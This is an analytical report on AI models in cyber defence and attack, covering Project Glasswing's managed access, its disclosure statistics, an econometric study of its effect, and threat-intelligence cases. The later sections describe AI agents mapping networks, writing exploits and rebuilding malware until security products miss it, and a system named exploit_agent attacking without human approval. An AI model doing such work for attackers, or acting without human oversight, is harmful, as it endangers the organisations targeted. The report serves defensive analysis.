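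Both companies now also try to reach smaller organisations through products and other firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare can use the Daybreak models in their services without giving customers direct access to the models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available through Claude Security, the company's code-scanning tool. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source software.

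Early access helps most where an organisation already pays for security services. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do much for the rest, since small public bodies are fragmented customers with little money. They want governments to fund tools that suit these organisations and engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems.

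The US government can also take access away from other countries. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and international access to Fable returned on 1 July.

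A 19-day break wouldn't ruin most security projects, but foreign governments can't be sure the next one will be as short. The French president said European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a backup. The backup is worth having, but attackers can download open-weight models on the same day, so a country that relies on them has no head start.

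Anthropic has been extending access abroad. The organisations it added in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. But the US government can revoke this access, so it is a weak basis for a country's defences.

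Some critics object to private companies deciding who gets early access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Early access also has commercial value, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, compete with security firms that had to wait. AI companies may also be poorly placed to choose. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that they design these programmes without the classified intelligence that would show which targets are in most danger.

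Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. For now, Anthropic publishes its criteria and reviews applicants for the top tier with the US government. The joint review brings in better intelligence but also gives more influence to a government that published no criteria for its June order. An independent body with public rules and a way to appeal would answer the objection better, though it might take longer to approve applicants.

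### Leaks

A programme that finds flaws faster than people can fix them builds up a dangerous backlog of undisclosed flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The PHP episode showed that one careless video can reveal a flaw.

For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic has published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the details. Attackers can't realistically work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that the company had them when it published the hash. This doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or a break-in at one of the partners.

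A leaked finding ends defenders' head start on only one flaw, while a stolen copy of the model could end it on all of them. Leaving flaws undiscovered is also risky, since attackers with a similar model will look for them later. The risk of leaks is therefore a better reason to fix flaws quickly and tell few people about them than to avoid searching.

### Restriction, resilience and wider access

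Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", think restriction gets too much attention. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the best models are "at most a few months" ahead of publicly available ones. Extending that lead would require increasingly intrusive controls, such as licences for releasing models, and a defence that relies on keeping models scarce could fail all at once if somebody found a cheaper way to train them. They would rather make society resilient through better patching, rewards for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted testing for schools and hospitals as well as technology companies.

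Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the automated tools that have for years searched software for flaws far faster than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because many of those tools report a crash and leave the difficult work of writing an exploit to a person, while the models of 2026 can do both. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that teenagers could take down major websites for a period in the early internet.

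They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. Toner, who supports delaying the spread of dangerous models, also rejects trying to prevent it indefinitely. The disagreement is mostly about how much effort to spend on lengthening a head start that everyone expects to end. Under the table's assumptions, three extra months could decide the outcome for the hospital but would make no difference to the browser. The controller would still need its barrier under all but the longest estimates.

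Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but think the extra time is wasted unless defenders get much more than a log-in. They cite China's Covid policy as a warning. It kept the virus out for about two years, but too few vulnerable old people had taken a vaccine when it ended, and a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send people to install them.

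Wider access would bring more of these defenders in sooner, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. But it also makes vetting harder. Suppose one approved applicant in 1,000 is working for an attacker. With 200 approved applicants, the chance of letting in at least one attacker is about 18%. With 200,000, the developer would let in about 200 and would have to rely on detecting their misuse as it happens. Services that keep the model with a vetted partner avoid part of this problem, because they can protect many customers without giving each of them an account.

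## What Project Glasswing changed for defenders and attackers

If Project Glasswing's head start worked, defenders who had it should have fixed more flaws than they would have without it, and attackers should eventually have fewer to use. Seven months of records give good evidence of extra fixes at large companies and much weaker evidence of them in open-source software, but they don't yet show that attackers are worse off.

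The partners mostly searched their own products, while Anthropic searched open-source projects. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' findings, but Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source work.

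### What happened to the open-source findings

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the first totals to a mailing list in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity's (2026) analysis for VulnCheck. Anthropic (2026) published the latest totals on 2 November.

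| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | about 1,900 | 4,458 |

Some of the 37,966 candidates are not flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it.

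Garrity's count of fixes is much lower than Anthropic's. He works from its public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, or 19% of the candidates. After removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, he was left with 5,276, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 4,866 as reported and 193 as not yet reported. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) described the 217 as less than 0.5% of everything found and the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276. The correct figures are 0.57% and 92%. (The 4,866 are 13% of all the candidates.)

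Even the corrected 0.57% is a poor measure of how well maintainers are keeping up, since Anthropic hasn't sent them most of the candidates. About 4% of reported flaws have been fixed by Garrity's count, and 12% by Anthropic's. Anthropic normally keeps a flaw's details secret for about 45 days after a patch, which could explain part of the difference. That period should have ended by November for the 421 flaws patched by late August, but the ledger's count of fixed flaws had risen only from 202 to 217 by then, and Anthropic hasn't explained why.

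The fall from 18% to 12% is less worrying than it looks, because Anthropic sent more than half the reports after late August and maintainers conventionally get 90 days to prepare a fix. The flaws reported by 22 May are a fairer test, since maintainers had known about them for at least 164 days by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, only 39% would be patched. The true share is probably lower, although Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some reports were probably duplicates or not worth acting on.

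### How many of the flaws were real

Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates for Anthropic and judged 94.2% of them valid. Garrity doubts this figure because of the many duplicates and withdrawals in the ledger. Anthropic also defines "valid" generously, counting flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Anthropic's scan of curl, the data-transfer program, shows that most findings can be real bugs even when few are security flaws. The curl project asked for the scan in October and received 45 reports of vulnerabilities on 5 November. An early count found that 19 of the first 34 weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final verdict on all 45: five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that weren't bugs, and one completely wrong report whose advice would have created the flaw it described.

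Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic hadn't exaggerated the severity much in this case, since it rated 44 of the reports low and one medium. But among findings in the August ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

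In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Some patches were missing because it was early, and outsiders have since been able to check more of the claims using the ledger. His complaint about secrecy still applies to most of the partners' findings.

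Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Stenberg was also unimpressed when it found one minor vulnerability in curl in May, and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) calls the launch a successful marketing stunt. But SecurityWeek reported that other AI tools had already helped identify 200 to 300 issues in curl, which made it a hard test. Mozilla's result and a US government test of exploit writing suggest that Mythos does outperform other models. It scored 57.2 on the government test, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 38.1 and 40.7. Writing exploits isn't the same as finding flaws, though, and most of the evidence on finding flaws comes from Anthropic and its partners.

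### Why companies kept up and volunteers fell behind

Anthropic said in May that customers of its code-scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says customers patched more because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who learn of the flaw from someone else.

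A company that finds a flaw in its own product can give it directly to a paid engineer who knows the code. For an open-source flaw, an outside firm first reproduces the problem, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Then a maintainer, who may be working in their spare time, has to assess the report and write the patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

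By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%), so much of the delay comes after they have seen the problem. In May, Anthropic said severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include flaws that were still open, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each. Even at two weeks per flaw, a maintainer who fixed them one after another would need 15 weeks, slightly more than the conventional 90 days.

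In October Anthropic introduced a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which is how curl got its 45 reports. Garrity says this moves the work of checking onto the people Glasswing promised to help. Maintainers were already doing much of that work. As of May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports (71%) had gone to them without an outside check. By November the share had fallen to 63%, but the number had nearly tripled, to 3,225. Maintainers requested many of these reports, which makes the arrangement fairer but doesn't give a small project more time to write patches.

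While a flaw goes unreported, someone else may find it too. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL case in which the security company AISLE supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Users benefited from these earlier fixes, but attackers may also find such flaws.

### Comparing companies with and without access

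AI tools were improving for everyone, so a rise in fixes at the partner companies doesn't prove that Glasswing caused it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to isolate the effect of access. The study covers all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

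His treated group is 13 organisations, the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined. Mosk compares the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

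where N is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month, and access is 1 for a partner once it has joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some companies always disclosing more than others, and the month effect removes changes common to everyone. What remains, β, is the partners' extra growth. He estimates it at 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. For a partner that had averaged 29 disclosures a month, that means about 36 more.

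This is the effect of access only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. As a check, Mosk repeated the calculation as if Glasswing had started in April 2025. This placebo test gave β = −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, so the groups weren't already growing at different rates a year earlier.

The placebo test can't rule out some other change in early 2026 that helped only the partners. One candidate is the February release of Claude Opus 4.6, a public Anthropic model that Chinese firms couldn't use either. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls from 120% to about 63%. That may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos in March and the calculation counts that month's rise as part of the earlier change.

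The partners also aren't a random sample, because Anthropic picked some of the largest software makers in the United States. In the Chinese group, by contrast, five companies, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the flaws. Mosk therefore also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese companies, ending the comparison in May because some of those companies may have joined the project in June. The estimated increase was only about 40%, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the test used.

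This comparison may understate the effect, because some of the 26 could have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic gave access to at the launch. Coopersmith, who works for Oracle, one of the 26, wrote in May that Anthropic's update had identified the company as a partner. Adding Russian firms to the Chinese group made no difference, but those firms contributed only 10 flaws.

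China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If officials had begun holding back more flaws after April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and made the partners' growth look larger. Mosk found no sign of this. Disclosures by Chinese vendors rose from 46 to 62 a month, and those through independent bodies rose from 99 to 123. He can't rule out that officials kept some flaws out of every public database, but they would have had to withhold a great many to account for a doubling.

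Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar spike in disclosures of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 large software organisations after Glasswing began. The 21 include Adobe and Samsung, which weren't launch partners, so the spike is evidence of a broad rise in serious disclosures rather than of the effect of access through Glasswing. Epoch thinks some of the increase almost certainly happened because vulnerabilities became easier to find.

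### Better fixes or only more reports

The extra disclosures were not mainly trivial. Relative to the Chinese firms, partners disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled. Credited discoveries by the partners' own security teams rose from about four per company each month to 32, which is hard to explain unless the teams had better tools or were searching much harder.

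Most of the additional flaws also seem to have been new discoveries. Companies reserve a CVE number when they confirm a flaw and publish it later. The median time between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, whereas releasing a backlog of old flaws would have lengthened it.

Mosk tested whether the extra work slowed repairs by looking at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers, because the number of these flaws doesn't depend on what the makers find themselves. Partners fixed them no more slowly than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Repairs were already slow, typically taking more than three months. Organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, shipping fixes a median of one day after publication.

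These tests cover only flaws that became public, so they would miss a private backlog. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 severe flaws after about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations. The 10,000 come from a larger group of partners, but the difference suggests that many flaws were still waiting for a fix. Such a backlog would also explain why Garrity can call Glasswing's CVEs a sliver of the year's total. Anthropic lists only 230 CVEs from its open-source work, and flaws that partners find in their own products don't appear in its ledger.

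After Project Glasswing launched, some outside researchers shifted from partners' code to other companies' code. Mosk tracked 7,237 researchers who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024 and didn't work for a partner. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were as likely as before to stay active. If they moved because the partners were finding the same flaws first, companies without Mythos gained some extra scrutiny of their code as a result.

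But the shift was small. For the researchers most focused on partners' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun in 2025. Total outside reports to the partners tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024.

### Fewer attacks, or more flaws that nobody attacked?

Mosk's most encouraging result is that, after the launch, the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. That is about two thirds of the 1.4% share before the launch. But the share could fall either because attackers exploited fewer flaws or because more flaws were disclosed.

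The 13 partners disclosed about 379 flaws a month before the launch, so the 1.4% that were exploited came to about 5.4 a month. After the launch, they disclosed about 1,500 a month. This fourfold rise exceeds the estimated 120% because Mosk's equation weights every firm equally, including Microsoft and Google, whose disclosures grew enormously, and subtracts growth at the Chinese firms. If attackers had kept exploiting 5.4 flaws a month, the share would have dropped to 0.36%, a fall of 1.06 points. The rise in disclosures can therefore account for the whole 0.9-point fall even if no attacks were prevented.

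Mosk reaches much the same conclusion and calls the fall "dilution". Both before and after the launch, partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. He doesn't use the Chinese firms to test for a change in this number, because attacks on their products take too long to come to light. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack is 175 days for the Chinese firms and zero for the partners.

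The comparison with the 26 other large companies is more consistent with a real decline in exploitation. The share of partners' flaws exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, while disclosures rose by about two thirds. If the number of exploited flaws had stayed the same, the rise in disclosures would have lowered the share by only 40% (1 − 1/1.67). Mosk's central estimate is that the number of exploited flaws fell by about a third relative to those companies. However, the 95% confidence interval implied by his standard error runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise, and the comparison covers only two months after the launch.

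A head start should prevent zero-day attacks, but the partners' number of zero-days, about four a month, did not detectably change. The share of their flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure did fall, by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms. However, companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, whereas an AI system reading source code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using. Adding thousands of those lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

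The zero-day result suggests that attackers hadn't yet used the extra flaws. Fixing them could prevent later attacks, but attackers had probably developed most of their mid-2026 zero-days before the launch, so the benefit would take time to appear. It would also be hard to detect in so few cases. At four a month, Mosk would expect 24 in six months, and a fall to 18 could easily be chance.

Publishing so many more flaws could also have helped attackers. Public exploit code for the partners' flaws grew roughly in line with disclosures, and a widely used scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. Attackers therefore had more flaws and exploit code available, but there is no sign that they used the additional material. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity likewise said that the number of exploited flaws across all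 software wasn't growing from year to year. However, Google's smaller count of exploited flaws did rise in 2026.

That reassurance is weakest for people who install updates late. Mosk can see when a company releases a fix but not when anyone installs it, and Anthropic gives the same warning about its 629 patches. For slow updaters, the relevant number is how many flaws attackers began exploiting after disclosure, and Mosk's data can't show whether it rose or fell. His central estimate is a fall of about 20%, but the 95% interval runs from a 78% fall to almost a tripling.

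## How fast attackers and defenders took up generative AI

Mosk could count the flaws that attackers exploited, but his data can't show which attackers used AI. The main evidence of attackers' AI use comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which AI and security companies describe the misuse and break-ins they have found. The evidence of defenders' use comes from product announcements, trials and surveys, and is just as patchy.

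The table below lists attackers' and defenders' uses of generative AI in order of publication and applies the same definitions to both. "Demonstration" means a use of AI worked in a test. "First use" means somebody tried it on a real target or relied on it to protect a real system. "Routine use" means many unconnected groups had made it part of their ordinary work.

| Made public | Attackers | Defenders |
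|---|---|---|
| January–April 2024 | State-linked groups use chatbots for research, translation and coding (first use) | Microsoft tests a chatbot on security analysts, then puts it on sale (demonstration, then first use) |
| August 2024–January 2025 | Groups from several countries use Gemini, Google's chatbot, for everyday tasks (routine use) | GitHub offers customers AI-written fixes; Google's AI finds a new flaw in SQLite (both first use) |
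| July–November 2025 | Coding agents help with extortion and spying; malware asks a model for commands (all first use) | 30% of surveyed security professionals say they have AI tools in operation (routine use at a minority of organisations) |
| April–May 2026 | Criminals prepare a zero-day exploit apparently made with AI (first use, possibly only attempted) | Glasswing partners search their own products for flaws (routine use at large companies) |
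| September–November 2026 | Agents run several stages of attacks for spies, criminals and lone hackers (routine use); one system turns patches into attacks without approval (first use) | Microsoft credits AI with much of a record number of fixes (routine use at large companies) |

The dates in the two columns aren't fully comparable. A company usually announces a defensive tool as soon as it works, but an attacker's first use becomes public only if somebody notices it, investigates and decides to publish. Attackers may therefore have started earlier than the dates listed, but not later, so any lead defenders seem to have is probably smaller than it looks.

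### From writing help to running break-ins

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI published paired reports on five hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft said the groups used language models to research targets, improve scripts and get help with foreign languages. The companies' response included blocking the hackers' accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024), but this works only for models on a company's own servers. Defenders were also at an early stage. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes them as "only beginning" to recognise and apply generative AI.

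A year later, Google found much the same among users of Gemini. According to TechTarget's account of the January 2025 report, Chinese and North Korean groups used Gemini for reconnaissance and coding, which made them faster but gave them no new abilities. Google saw little use by Russian groups, but they may just have preferred other models. Five months later, Google caught one of them, APT28, using an open-weight Chinese model against targets in Ukraine.

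APT28's malware used a language model to write the commands that collected a victim's documents. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes this as the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Any competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, so the attackers probably gained little from using the model. Another program in the report was designed to keep rewriting itself to avoid antivirus software, but its developer had switched that feature off, and the program couldn't yet break into anything.

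Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, made a bigger difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The same report describes someone with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

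### What the agent did in the GTG-1002 case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the spying campaign that a group it calls GTG-1002 ran against about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people picked the targets, and Claude Code then mapped their networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the networks, and the final choice of what to take.

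Two worked examples in the report suggest that people spent little time overseeing Claude. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. In both, people accounted for at most about 14% of the total time (10 minutes out of 70, or 20 out of 140). That fits Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But the examples leave out the time people spent building the system, and people made the most important decisions in the minutes that were counted.

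The agent was also unreliable. Its output included passwords that didn't work and public information labelled as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four or five out of 30 targets, the success rate was around 15%. That rate would be useless in a system for installing patches, but it may well satisfy a spy who gets into a government agency. The case supports the argument that attackers can accept lower reliability than defenders, though it shows that attackers also have to verify AI output.

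The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so AI provided labour rather than new techniques. At its peak the campaign sent several requests a second to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic eventually detected it because of the sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A group linked to Russian intelligence had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they didn't. Security companies rely on new detections to slow attackers down, and this group had made the delay very short. In another case, criminals used one stolen developer token to gain full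 control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Only one of these cases involved Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. This is modest evidence that restricting those models kept them from attackers. But the attackers did all of this damage with models that anyone could use, and managed access to the strongest models does nothing to prevent that.

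### The first AI-assisted zero-day

In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was still describing attackers' productivity gains from AI in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. The May edition reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. It bypassed two-factor authentication but still required a valid password.

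Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence included unnecessary explanatory comments in the script, a tidy textbook style and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google also argues that language models are good at noticing this sort of mistake, where one part of a program contradicts a rule set elsewhere, which makes it plausible but not certain that AI found the flaw.

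Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. Claims Journal (2026) reported without this qualification that the attack was blocked. It also quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, who thought the case was probably the "tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but one case can't show how many others there are.

### An attack system with nobody in the loop

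In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, the first automated system it has seen find flaws and attack them without human approval. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google described the operators as Russian-speaking because their code contained comments in Russian. Google didn't name a group or a state. Data on the server suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

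The server held data stolen from victims, so somebody had used it for real attacks. But Google didn't say how many victims it found, and NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't explicitly tie the thefts to an exploit the system had written. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, which could account for some of the stolen data. A comment in the configuration file, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), refers to an "exploit_agent pilot". The system ran, but nobody outside the operation knows how well it worked.

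GTG-1002's operators approved attacks before they went ahead, while exploit_agent's operators let it attack by itself. Better models may explain part of this change, but the targets also differed. Someone attacking unpatched websites in bulk has much less reason to check each attempt than a spy targeting a particular ministry.

Free attack kits are probably a bigger practical problem than this one server. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using a kit called ARTEX since at least August against banks, government bodies, healthcare organisations and energy companies. According to Help Net Security, Google thinks these kits "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

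Attackers can take up defenders' time even when their exploits fail. After PHP's developers released their patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. If each check took half an hour, 300 checks would take 150 hours.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Hultquist as saying that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. According to Hindustan Times, Mandiant wrote in March that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were a direct result of AI. This is consistent with the GTG-1002 case, because Mandiant investigates break-ins across many clients, and a handful of AI-run intrusions would hardly show in the total.

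### What defenders gained

Email filtering is the oldest routine use of AI in defence. Providers used machine learning to catch spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) long before chatbots existed. In late 2024 Google said that adding a language model had helped Gmail block 20% more spam. A provider can improve its filter for all its users at once, so the protection delay is very short, at least for messages the filter recognises.

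Other evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack. Before Microsoft put Copilot for Security on sale in April 2024, it ran a randomised trial in which experienced analysts completed test tasks 22% faster with the tool and were 7% more accurate. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono and Xu, 2024), a study of real incidents by two Microsoft researchers, found that organisations that adopted generative AI resolved incidents about 30% faster on average. Bono and Xu call this an association, since organisations that buy a new tool may be improving in other ways too.

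Google reported in 2024 that a language model cut the time its staff spent writing incident summaries by 51%, though writing summaries is only a small part of incident response. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amounts of data from the GTG-1002 campaign, which is closer to the central work, but gave no figure for the time saved.

GitHub reported in August 2024 that, during code review, developers took a median of 28 minutes to apply an AI-suggested security fix, compared with 90 minutes to fix such problems by hand. Developers may have accepted the AI's suggestions for the easier flaws, so the true time saving could be smaller.

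In a 2025 survey by ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, 30% of respondents said they had built AI security tools into their operations, and another 42% were testing or exploring them. The respondents work in security, so the survey leaves out small firms with no security staff. The share of all organisations using these tools must therefore be lower.

Defenders' gains look much smaller than the attacker's in the GTG-1002 case, partly because the figures come from different kinds of users and different years. If a 30% saving applied to analysts' working time, a team that handled 100 incidents a week could handle about 143. An attacker who does only 14% of the work personally can run about seven times as many operations. But the 30% is an average across ordinary customers using 2024 chatbots, while the 14% comes from a well-resourced group using an agent a year later, in a case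 that Anthropic published because it was extraordinary. Defenders who gave agents the same freedom might save much more time. Many won't give them that freedom, because an agent that invents findings can harm a defender more than an attacker when it is working on the defender's own network.

### How far to trust threat reports

A threat report is good evidence that at least one attacker had done something by a certain date, but poor evidence of how common it was. AI companies see only what people do with their own models. Google, for example, doesn't think the criminals with the zero-day used Gemini. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected Chinese group that ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, where no AI company could watch the group's requests.

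Investigators also catch careless attackers more easily than careful ones. Google could study exploit_agent because somebody had left the server exposed. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report had revealed a server's address and several access tokens. A careful attacker would also delete the comments and invented scores that make AI-written code recognisable. The public record therefore probably understates the abilities of the best attackers, though it may also leave out many failed attempts.

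Companies choose what to publish, and they have products to sell. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report aren't typical. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI defence product alongside the findings. This is a reason to be wary of the headline more than the details, since exploit_agent could be real without marking the start of a new era. Anthropic's reports are more credible in one respect, because they disclose embarrassing misuse of its own product.

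Trends are especially hard to interpret. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Better detection could explain much of the rise in higher-risk accounts' share of bans. Suppose 300 lower-risk and 300 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year, and Anthropic always catches half of the lower-risk ones. If it catches 25% of the higher-risk accounts at first and 64% later, their share of banned accounts goes from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. Detection probably didn't improve that much, but data on banned accounts alone aren't enough to tell. The study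 also leaves out accounts whose activity Anthropic couldn't describe in enough detail.

The study is more useful for showing what attackers used AI for. About 69% of the 832 accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malware, while 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Over the year, phishing became somewhat less common among these accounts and work inside networks somewhat more common, which fits a gradual move from preparation to live attacks.

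By September 2026 Google was working on the assumption that every attacker used AI in some way. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* recounts one of Google's examples, a criminal who planned, built and ran a password-stealing campaign in under six hours. The assumption is sensible for someone defending a network, but it isn't a measurement of how many attackers use AI. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many attacks succeeded because of AI.

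### Phishing and exploitation compared

Attackers barely had to wait for AI that could help with phishing. A general chatbot can write a convincing email, and the public got chatbots at about the same time as security teams did, so h was close to zero. The review of 183 papers and reports found that AI had its largest real-world effect in attacks that target people. Google reported that by late 2025 almost every notable AI tool advertised on criminal forums offered help with phishing.

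Experiments suggest that AI-written phishing emails improved quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and colleagues found that 30 to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules. In their 2024 follow-up, a fully automated system researched each target and wrote them a personalized email. This time 54% of recipients clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

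The follow-up had 101 participants in four groups of about 25, so the 54% could easily be off by nearly 20 points either way. A click also doesn't mean that a password was stolen. In practice, AI lowers the cost of writing personal emails, so an attacker who once wrote them only to executives can now send them to everybody. Filters can improve, but log-in methods that a fake website can't capture are a better defence because they work however convincing the email is.

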